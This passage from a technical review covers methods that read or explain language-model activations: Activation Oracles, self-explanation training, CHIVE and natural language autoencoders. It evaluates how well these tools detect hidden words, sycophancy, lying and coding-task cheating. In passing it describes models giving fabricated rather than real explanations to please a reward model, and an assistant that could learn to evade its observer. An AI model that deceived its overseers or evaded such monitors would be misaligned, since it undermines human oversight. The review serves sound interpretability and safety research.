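Millicent Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that earlier papers had used as evidence for verbalizers. Each question gives a subject and a relation and asks for the object. For example, if the subject is the United States and the relation is "currency", the answer is "dollar". The target model reads a text about the subject, and the verbalizer answers from the target model's activations. The researchers added a comparison in which an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question but no activations. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared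 in the first 20 tokens of the output.

They then tested whether activations contain enough information to rebuild the text by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct each input from its activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructions. The table gives the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Rebuilt text |
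|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

LatentQA did no better on average than a model that read the text. On Ministral 8B it did worse, scoring 0.61 against the text-only model's 0.68. The 20-token limit puts the text-only model at a disadvantage because it tends to give longer answers. LatentQA clearly outperformed the rebuilt text only on the two questions about athletes.

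These two experiments show that a verbalizer could get its benchmark scores by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call text inversion. They don't establish whether LatentQA works that way. To find out, Millicent Li and colleagues needed questions that the verbalizer could not answer from the text and its own knowledge.

### Invented people

Researchers created PersonaQA, a set of made-up people who each have a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies and interviews of these people, then gave it texts that named a person without stating these facts, and asked the verbalizer about the person. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, so a correct answer presumably came from the target model.

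In the first version of PersonaQA, the details fit the names, so a person with an Egyptian name probably comes from Egypt. LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones, even though the activations came from a model that had learned the shuffled details, so it was apparently guessing from the names. In the third version, PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and details were all invented. Both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored 0.00 on all six questions, although the target model had learned the facts.

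The zeros come from a very demanding test, because a verbalizer has to produce an invented word that it has never seen. The target model also may not retrieve a person's favourite drink when it reads their name, in which case the activation would contain little to read. A follow-up experiment suggests that this is part of the problem. It used a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers per question, and simple classifiers trained on the target model's activations averaged only about 0.25.

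The follow-up also contains what may be the strongest evidence against the method. When the researchers trained the verbalizer on the invented facts as well, LatentQA's average accuracy on the six questions rose to 0.24. They then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the facts. A verbalizer that reported only information stored in the target should have scored close to zero, but LatentQA averaged 0.27. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since there were so few options, but whether the target had been trained on the facts made no visible difference.

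### Controls for a verbalizer's answer

These experiments translate into four controls that anyone using a verbalizer can run.

| Control | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Give an ordinary copy of the verbalizer the target's input text and the same question | It does as well as the verbalizer |
| No activation | Ask the verbalizer the question without an activation, or with activations from unrelated text | It gives the same answer |
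| Rebuilt text | Reconstruct the input from the activations and have an ordinary model answer from that | It does as well as the verbalizer |
| One-sided knowledge | Ask about facts that only the target has learned, then about facts that only the verbalizer has learned | It misses the first kind or reports the second |

The text-only control is the easiest to run and will often be enough. But it can wrongly count against the verbalizer when the model that reads the text is a copy of the target. The copy computes much the same activations itself, so it may score as well as the verbalizer even if the verbalizer used its input. The control is more informative when the target has been fine-tuned and the text-only model has not.

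Rebuilding text requires training another model, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers can test the same thing with less compute by finding identical words in two different contexts, inserting only the activations on those words into the verbalizer, and checking whether its answer changes when it should.

All four controls test whether an explanation contains privileged information, but an explanation can pass them and still be wrong about how the target model works. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several clues about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself from the clues, which are privileged information, and report "Irish". This would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the target model had inferred about the user.

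### What survives the objection

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the PersonaQA results with their own version of the shuffled test. Their full training set raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% on open models. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference. They point out that the target models' knowledge was fragile, since the models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. These results suggest that oracles read some information from the activations, but not much. The results don't explain the zero scores on PersonaQA-Fantasy, because Karvonen and colleagues did not run that version.

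The Taboo results are a better answer, because the secret word isn't in the text and a verbalizer that only recovered the text would get it wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, add that without activations the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. The four oracles they tested, on 6,000 samples each, were right between 22% and 43% of the time. Only the target model has learned which word is secret, so these answers must contain privileged information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the same with another kind of verbalizer, which gave three different answers for three models that had read the same text.

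Verbalizers can therefore convey privileged information, and the objection applies only to benchmarks that don't require such information. But Taboo is a favourable case, because the researchers trained each target model to base its replies on one word, whatever the user asks. Even so, accuracy varied widely between words. The oracle for Qwen3-8B identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, and the one for Gemma 2 9B never identified "wave" or "song".

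### Oracles on safety tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released oracles for the Qwen3 models on problems closer to what a safety researcher would want to know. About half of the oracles' answers were too vague to check, and when pushed to be specific, the oracles often made things up. The researchers designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text could not help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three.

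In one test, the target model had to do arithmetic without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the target model's activations. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem.

In another test, the oracle had to distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones. In the sycophantic cases, the target model changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's best area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.60. The AUC is the chance that a random sycophantic case gets a higher rating than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. A simple probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, which inflates its score.

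The third used puzzles with a necessary fact removed. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the target model wrote both when a puzzle was complete and when it wasn't. The model's internal state presumably differed between the two versions, even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

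The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change its mind. About 10% of its answers were both specific and correct, but half of those were for cases that a model could solve from the preceding text. The researchers also edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed its mind for a different reason, but kept the words the same at the point where they read the activations. The oracle's answer sometimes changed correctly, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before that point.

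A verbalizer can also answer from what it learned in its own training rather than from the activations. Qwen models have learned facts about topics that the Chinese government censors, but avoid discussing them. When asked what the target was hiding, the oracle gave informative answers, but it revealed the censored facts more readily when it received no activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it had already learned the facts, and training it as an oracle had apparently made it more likely to state them.

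The oracles showed some evidence of reading the activations in three other tests. When the researchers steered the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader could see it in the text. It also beat a text-only model at predicting nearby words. When choosing among four possible reasons for a change of mind, it got 66% correct, against 47% for the text-only model, but that test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The other two tests are close to what the oracles were trained on. Predicting nearby words was most of their training, and talking like a pirate is an example of the instructions in the LatentQA data.

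### When the oracle gives no useful answer

An oracle can also fail because of how the question is worded. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. Qwen3-8B nearly always recommends walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo gave an oracle the activations from the words stating the model's recommendation, so the answer should have been easy to read. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

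It is a small study of one model and one puzzle, but a range from 13% to 69% is hard to dismiss. A negative result is weak evidence unless the same wording recovers the answer in a case where it is certainly present. When a question has fixed options, the oracle has to pick one even if it has read nothing from the activations. On activations from unrelated texts, Jo's oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so "drive" is almost uninformative as an answer to this question, while "walk" is fairly informative. The order of the options can also affect the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks each such question with the options in both orders. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) goes further and never shows its verbalizer the user's question, so the question can't suggest the answer.

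An oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. When Torrielli and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle found the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through. An oracle may also have more information than its written answers show. Nearly all of the oracle's wrong answers in Taboo named none of the 20 candidates, and many were words like "secret" or "password", taken from the prompts. When the researchers compared the probabilities the oracle gave the 20 candidates, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. An auditor needs a list of possible answers to do this, and rarely has one when looking for an unknown goal.

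Training an oracle on the suspect model itself can make it worse at reporting what that model has learned. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model found the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, and Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle had learned not to report it. The concept was present throughout training whatever the question was, so learning to ignore it may have been useful. An auditor is therefore better off with an oracle trained on the original model, and shouldn't take an oracle's failure to report a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

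Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly is a much better way to gauge its confidence than asking for a confidence rating. The ratings don't help, since the oracle for Gemma 2 9B output 100% almost every time.

### The developers' reply

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) responds to most of these complaints. The team includes Karvonen, who developed the original oracles, and Nanda, who worked on the critical study, so both sides agree on many of the problems.

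They attribute the vague answers partly to the LatentQA questions. Many of these can't be answered from the activations, so training on them teaches an oracle to guess. To replace them, they have a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that half. They also train on the target model's own writing, use five neighbouring layers at once, and insert the activations more strongly. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.44.

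The reply partly succeeds in reducing vagueness and invention. The score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 69% to 85%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.08 to 0.21, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues say that their oracles still hallucinate often. They recommend asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agree. In Taboo this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded about 80% of the cases.

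They attribute the failure on sycophancy largely to scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like chance even when they give "yes" a higher probability when it is the correct answer. On their own version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. However, Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC and got 0.60, so scoring explains less of the failure than this result suggests. The difference between the two AUCs presumably comes from the models and examples.

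Some earlier tests may also have given the oracle too few activations. When asked to explain why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.3 out of 5 with one activation and 2.1 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match a model that read the text.

The reply is weaker against the objection from Millicent Li and colleagues. Bauer and colleagues report a substantial improvement on the new benchmark's test with identical words in different contexts, which is direct evidence against pure text inversion. But the benchmark's persona test comes from Karvonen and colleagues, so it still doesn't include the invented people of PersonaQA-Fantasy. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for specific tasks also matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

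As a particularly strict text-only control, Bauer and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. Early in the project, this copy did about as well as the oracle. They consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence and did not publish the figures. If the result held on every task, they say, an oracle could still help find out what a particular activation contains or audit a different model, but it would be no more useful for monitoring than reading the text.

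## Training a model to explain its own computations

Activation Oracles learn mostly from questions that a reader of the text could answer. Li and colleagues instead ran interpretability experiments on the target model, wrote each result as a sentence, and fine-tuned an explainer to produce that sentence. If the explainer starts as a copy of the target model, this amounts to training a model to explain itself. Researchers can then test directly for privileged access by training a different model on the same sentences and comparing the two.

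### Turning experiments into sentences

Li and colleagues trained explainers on three kinds of question.

| Question | Experiment | Example of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | Collect the texts on which the feature fires and have a language model describe them | "City names", for a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" |
| What would patching this activation change? | Copy an activation from the run on "Rome is the capital of" into the run on "Paris is the capital of" | The output would change to "Italy" |
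| What would removing this part of the input change? | Ask a multiple-choice question with "Hint: B" attached, then ask it again without the hint | The output would change to "C" |

All three use the same loss, which is the ordinary one for fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M},q)\mid q\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the target model, $q$ is a question about it, and $T(\mathcal{M},q)$ is the sentence that states the experiment's result. The loss falls as the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ gives that sentence a higher probability. An explainer trained with this loss imitates examples, like the text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, but it can do well on new questions only by predicting the results of new experiments.

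For features, the explainer receives the direction in place of a word in the question. The labels are machine-written descriptions of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a public database. For patching, the question includes the input text, the position and layers of the patch, and the inserted activation. The input lists a few possible answers, such as France, Spain and Italy. Li and colleagues patched eight or nine neighbouring layers at once to get enough cases where the output changed, and balanced the data so an explainer couldn't score well by always predicting no change. The hint questions came from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

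### What the explainers learned

For patching and hints, an answer counted as correct only if it stated both whether the output would change and what the output would be. The table shows how often each explainer was right about Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

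Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in roughly half. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, Llama trained to explain itself again scored higher than Qwen, but by a smaller margin, with 48.6% against 41.7% on patching and 63.8% against 56.7% on hints.

The target model for the feature experiments was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained explainers only on SAE features, then tested them on held-out SAE features, whole activations, and differences between two activations. A judge model rated the descriptions of SAE features by how well they matched the labels. The other two columns show simulation scores. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

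| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations | Differences | Similarity to the target's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 | |

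Llama-3.1-70B is a much more capable model than the target, but it did worse. Its activations are twice as long, so it needs a learned conversion to read the target's. When that conversion started from random numbers, the 70B model scored 63.9 on SAE features. The researchers then trained the conversion in advance to match the 70B model's own activations on the same text as closely as possible. This raised the score to 74.1 and nearly tripled the score on whole activations, so much of the larger model's disadvantage came from the difference in activation format.

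SelfIE, which uses the untrained target model as the explainer, scored 43.3 on whole activations, counting the best of five attempts. This is well above the trained Qwen and 70B explainers and not far below the trained Llama's 49.7. For whole activations, using the target model seems to have helped more than training did.

The format also helps explain why self-explanation needs relatively little data. When trained on 0.8% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final performance, which was lower than Llama's. Presumably Llama can already interpret its own directions and mostly has to learn how to describe them, while Qwen also has to learn what Llama's directions mean. The 0.8% sample is still 1,024 features per layer, or roughly 32,000 labelled descriptions in all.

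### Self-knowledge or similar activations

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do, but for features this holds only if close relatives count as versions of the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, described the target's features as well as the target did. On whole activations, too, models more similar to the target scored higher. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B described Gemma 2 9B's features better than Gemma 2 9B itself did, by 57 to 43. An explainer of features apparently needs activations in a compatible format and enough general ability to describe them, but it doesn't need to be the target. This fits Song and colleagues' results on similar models.

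The patching and hint results are harder to interpret because the only other explainer came from a different model family. On patching, reading the inserted activation accounts for little of Qwen's lead. When Li and colleagues asked the question without the activation, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's 54.1% with the activation. In about half the cases the patch changes nothing, so Qwen only has to recognise this and give its usual answer, while a model from another family has to learn what Qwen's usual answer would be.

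The hint task gives Qwen an even larger advantage of this kind. Qwen can state what its answer would be without the hint by answering the question again and reporting the result. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation. They accept that it uses privileged access, since nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. But their definition of introspection also requires a second-order computation, which is a computation about the model's own processing, and answering a question again need not involve one.

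The missing test is to train Llama-3-8B on Llama-3.1-8B's patching and hint results. If it matched the target again, similarity would be enough to explain the results on all three tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the same gap. It found that models' own explanations helped a reader predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models did, but those other models also came from different families.

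Lindsey interprets earlier results of this kind as showing that models model themselves better than they model others, because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions. He does not think the results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process anything. That reading fits these results too. In practice, someone who only needs descriptions of features is better off fine-tuning the target model or a close relative than using a larger model from another family.

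### Which model the explanation describes

The target model stays frozen while the explainer trains, so by the end the explainer is no longer exactly the model it describes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The difference hardly matters to an auditor of a fixed model, who can keep the original and use the fine-tuned copy only to explain it. It matters more to a developer who wants to release one model that explains its own behaviour, because the training labels describe an earlier version of that model.

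Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which version such explanations describe. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its behaviour would change if part of the input were removed. In one task that part was a hint, in another it was an instruction to judge a Reddit user's conduct, and in the third it was a statement of the user's role, which could affect whether the model refused a request. The labels all came from the model as it was before training. To keep the model's behaviour close to the original, the researchers added a second term to the loss:

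$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e\mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{M}}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards the correct explanation $e$ of the original model $\mathcal{M}_0$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that measures how far the trained model's answers $y$ have moved from the original's.

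The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, so in some cases an explanation could fit the old behaviour or the new, but not both. In these cases, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for conduct and 63% for refusals, although its training had rewarded only descriptions of the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

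The researchers tested the simpler possibility that the new behaviour was just easier to describe by training a fresh copy of the original model to explain the drifted one. The copy was right 78.5% of the time on hints, compared with about 88% for the drifted model explaining itself. The copy also drifted during its own training, and its explanations fitted its own new behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to explain.

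Self-simulation would account for this. If the model learns to work out and report what it would answer without the hint, it uses its current parameters to do so, and its explanations change whenever its answers do. Activation patching gives some support. Patches that changed the trained model's answer to the question with the hint tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the second term and 0.20 in the original model. But the explanation has to state the answer without the hint, and for that answer the correlation appeared in only one of the two patching directions. The researchers have not explained this asymmetry.

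### When the coupling fails

Coupling depends on the training set-up. On the hint task, Guo and colleagues varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Coupling appeared | Coupling failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping behaviour close to the original ($\lambda$) | 0.005 or more | 0 |
| Share of labels that agree with the model's current behaviour | 70% or more | 60% or less |
| Size of the trained add-on (LoRA rank) | 96 or more | 80 or less |
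| Learning rate | 0.00001 or more | 0.000005 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on the rank. With $\lambda$ at 0, the trained model explained its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling mainly requires the labels to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. Some of their results don't fit this. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its labels but strengthened the coupling. The researchers also replaced all of Qwen's labels with ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. That is below the apparent threshold of 70%, but Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The threshold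 comes from an experiment with five times the usual learning rate, because wrong labels did little harm at the usual rate. These results don't support treating 70% as a general rule. A developer who relies on coupling needs to measure it in their own model, by rerunning the model after training and comparing its explanations with its current behaviour.

If coupling holds up, it would be useful because developers keep changing a model's behaviour, which leaves its labels out of date. Guo and colleagues taught a model the answers to nonsense science questions while training it to explain its behaviour only on real ones. The model then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of the nonsense questions. Explanations also tracked behaviour changes caused by ordinary training data, including a set of warm, empathetic replies that increases sycophancy. However, each model learned only one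 task with a fixed form of question, so these results provide little evidence about how models would answer open questions such as "Why did you do that?"

The method also needs training examples in which the behaviour sometimes changes and sometimes doesn't. Qwen's refusals rarely depended on the user's stated role, and removing the role led to a refusal in so few cases that the explainer never learned to predict them.

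### Rewarding faithful explanations

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model writes, whereas fine-tuning needs a correct sentence to imitate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, 2026) turned a faithfulness test called Phi-CCT into such a score. The test inserts a word or phrase into the input. Across many examples, it correlates whether the insertion changed the model's answer with whether the explanation mentions it, so a model gains nothing by mentioning every insertion or none.

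Training raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of task used in training, and to as much as 0.691 on other tasks. The skill transferred less well to other kinds of insertion. After training on random adverbs, Llama showed some ability to report the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not help it with adverbs. Qwen showed no comparable transfer. The models may have learned to report only particular kinds of influence, so a good score on one kind is weak evidence that a model can report the others.

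*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) also rewards agreement between explanations and behaviour, but lets training change either one. If a model claims that it ignores hints and then follows one, training can correct the claim or teach the model to ignore hints. Changing the behaviour may well improve the model, but it makes the explanation true only after training, so it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the original model gave a particular answer.

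The wrong reward can make explanations less faithful. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira et al., 2026) examines preference optimisation, a standard training stage in which a reward model scores a language model's responses. The reward model scores the explanation along with the answer, but it can't detect whether the explanation matches how the language model reached the answer. The language model can therefore get a higher score by giving an acceptable reason than by giving the real one. In controlled tests, it produced fewer misleading explanations when the reward model also received a causal attribution, which shows what the answer depended on.

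### Learning from unexpected behaviour

A planted hint is a convenient cause because everyone knows where to look. The causes of real behaviour are less obvious, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them:

1. Run the target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations, with 30 responses to each.
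2. Have another model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, rerun the target each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model, since "max" suggests an upper limit but the code uses it as a multiplier.

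Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether a specific edit would change the behaviour. The answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The "no" questions are not trivial, because each comes from an edit the agent chose to test.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new questions, both came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts. The training also helped with questions about planted hints, which it had not included. When a user had stated an opinion about someone's conduct, the untrained Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had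 made a difference and 9% of those where it had not (false alarms). The rates for Opus were 67% and 12%. Results were worse on exam questions with hints, where the false alarm rate was 53%, and the 397B model hardly ever answered "yes" about opinions.

This succeeded at predicting behaviour but gave no sign of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical questions about each of the two models, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with nearly the same pair. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that such varied questions require more training before it appears. The difference between the tasks may also matter, because the answer in the hint task is a single letter that the model can quickly work out. For a CHIVE question,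 the model must predict how often some behaviour would occur across many long responses, which is much harder to simulate. Reading activations from outside did not help with these questions either. Opus scored an AUC of 0.814 for Gemma 3 27B from the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it could also use an Activation Oracle or one of two similar tools.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. When the models were asked why they had given an answer, the 397B model's accuracy at recognising when a hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the trained explanations helped weak listeners predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. For now, asking such a model whether a particular edit would change its answer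 is safer than asking why it gave the answer.

### A separate role for the explainer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage so far for a model that explains itself. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role in the conversation that shares the assistant's parameters and answers questions about the assistant. The researchers first fine-tuned the observer to predict the assistant's next response and to infer hidden instructions from the assistant's earlier responses. They then used reinforcement learning, partly on CHIVE questions. The observer states a probability $p$ that an edited prompt will produce some behaviour, and its reward depends on the squared difference $(p-f)^2$, where $f$ is the measured frequency of that behaviour. A separate training objective keeps the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

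The observer averaged an AUC of 0.907 on five tests for problems such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

That gap probably overstates the value of privileged access. Another outside model, without such training, reached 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the two trained models' scores understate what an outsider can do. A fairer estimate of the observer's lead is about 0.08, and even this comparison doesn't include a close relative of Qwen. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has only learned how the assistant tends to behave. They tested only yes-or-no judgements, and the test for cheating had only 40 items.

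When the observer reasoned in writing before answering, reinforcement learning raised its AUC from 0.719 to 0.823, but it did better still when it answered immediately. The researchers suspect that much of the difference comes from the format, since a stated probability is coarser than the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

Training the observer had a side effect that may be just as useful. Asking the assistant directly about its behaviour afterwards gave an AUC of 0.892, up from 0.776. It is unclear whether the training taught the assistant to report on itself or made its behaviour easier to detect. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

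### Errors in the labels

All of these explainers learn from experimental results, including the errors in them. The problem is clearest for features, whose labels are written by another language model. Li and colleagues inspected 100 of the explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They blamed the explainer for only about 27% of them. In about 43% the label was wrong or unclear, in 11% the judge had made a mistake, and the rest involved features that fire too rarely to describe well. In one case with a wrong label, the feature fired on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label was about technical and computational terms.

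As that case suggests, an explainer's descriptions can be better than the labels it was trained on. The trained Llama's descriptions had an average simulation score of 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the labels. If the errors in the labels are random, they have no pattern for the explainer to learn, so it may learn the correct pattern instead. But an explainer can learn consistent errors. If every label describes only a feature's strongest activations, the explainer will learn to do the same, and a test that uses similar labels will count its answers as correct.

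In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models on one-word explanations constructed with feature attribution, which estimates how much each word contributed to an answer. They call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful ones are unavailable. This training made the models' explanations more faithful on three classification tasks and in three styles of explanation, so imperfect labels can still help. But it can't teach a model about influences that the attribution method consistently misses.

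Labels from patching, hints and CHIVE are more reliable, because they record what the target did when someone reran it. They can still be noisy. For example, CHIVE's training labels are based on 10 responses per prompt, and a single edit may change several things. They are also narrow, since a prediction such as "The output would change to Italy" can be correct without showing that the model represents Rome as an Italian city, or how it gets from the city to the country. CHIVE's written explanations are meant to cover this too, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured outcomes for scoring.

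The trained explainer is therefore most useful for questions where running the experiment every time would take too much compute. It can answer thousands of them with little compute, and a checker can run the experiment for a random sample and for any answer that an important decision depends on.

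## Explanations trained to reconstruct an activation

Activation Oracles and self-explaining models both learn from correct answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose main training stage needs no correct answers. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward for the description. Researchers can therefore train on any activation, including ones whose content nobody knows, but the training does not check whether the description is true.

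### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after compressing it. An SAE compresses an activation into a few dictionary entries, while an NLA compresses it into at most a few hundred tokens of ordinary text. An NLA consists of two fine-tuned copies of the target model, which itself stays frozen:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe the content of a vector. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in the prompt, and the verbalizer writes several short snippets about it.
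2. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description but never the original text. A learned conversion then turns its own activation on the last token into a guess at the original activation.

Training the two together minimises the squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

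Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer AV, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, which discards its original length, as in an Activation Oracle.

They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

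The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. Suppose this guess has an average squared error of 0.6, and the NLA's reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.18. The FVE is then 1 − 0.18/0.6 = 0.70, so the NLA has removed 70% of that error.

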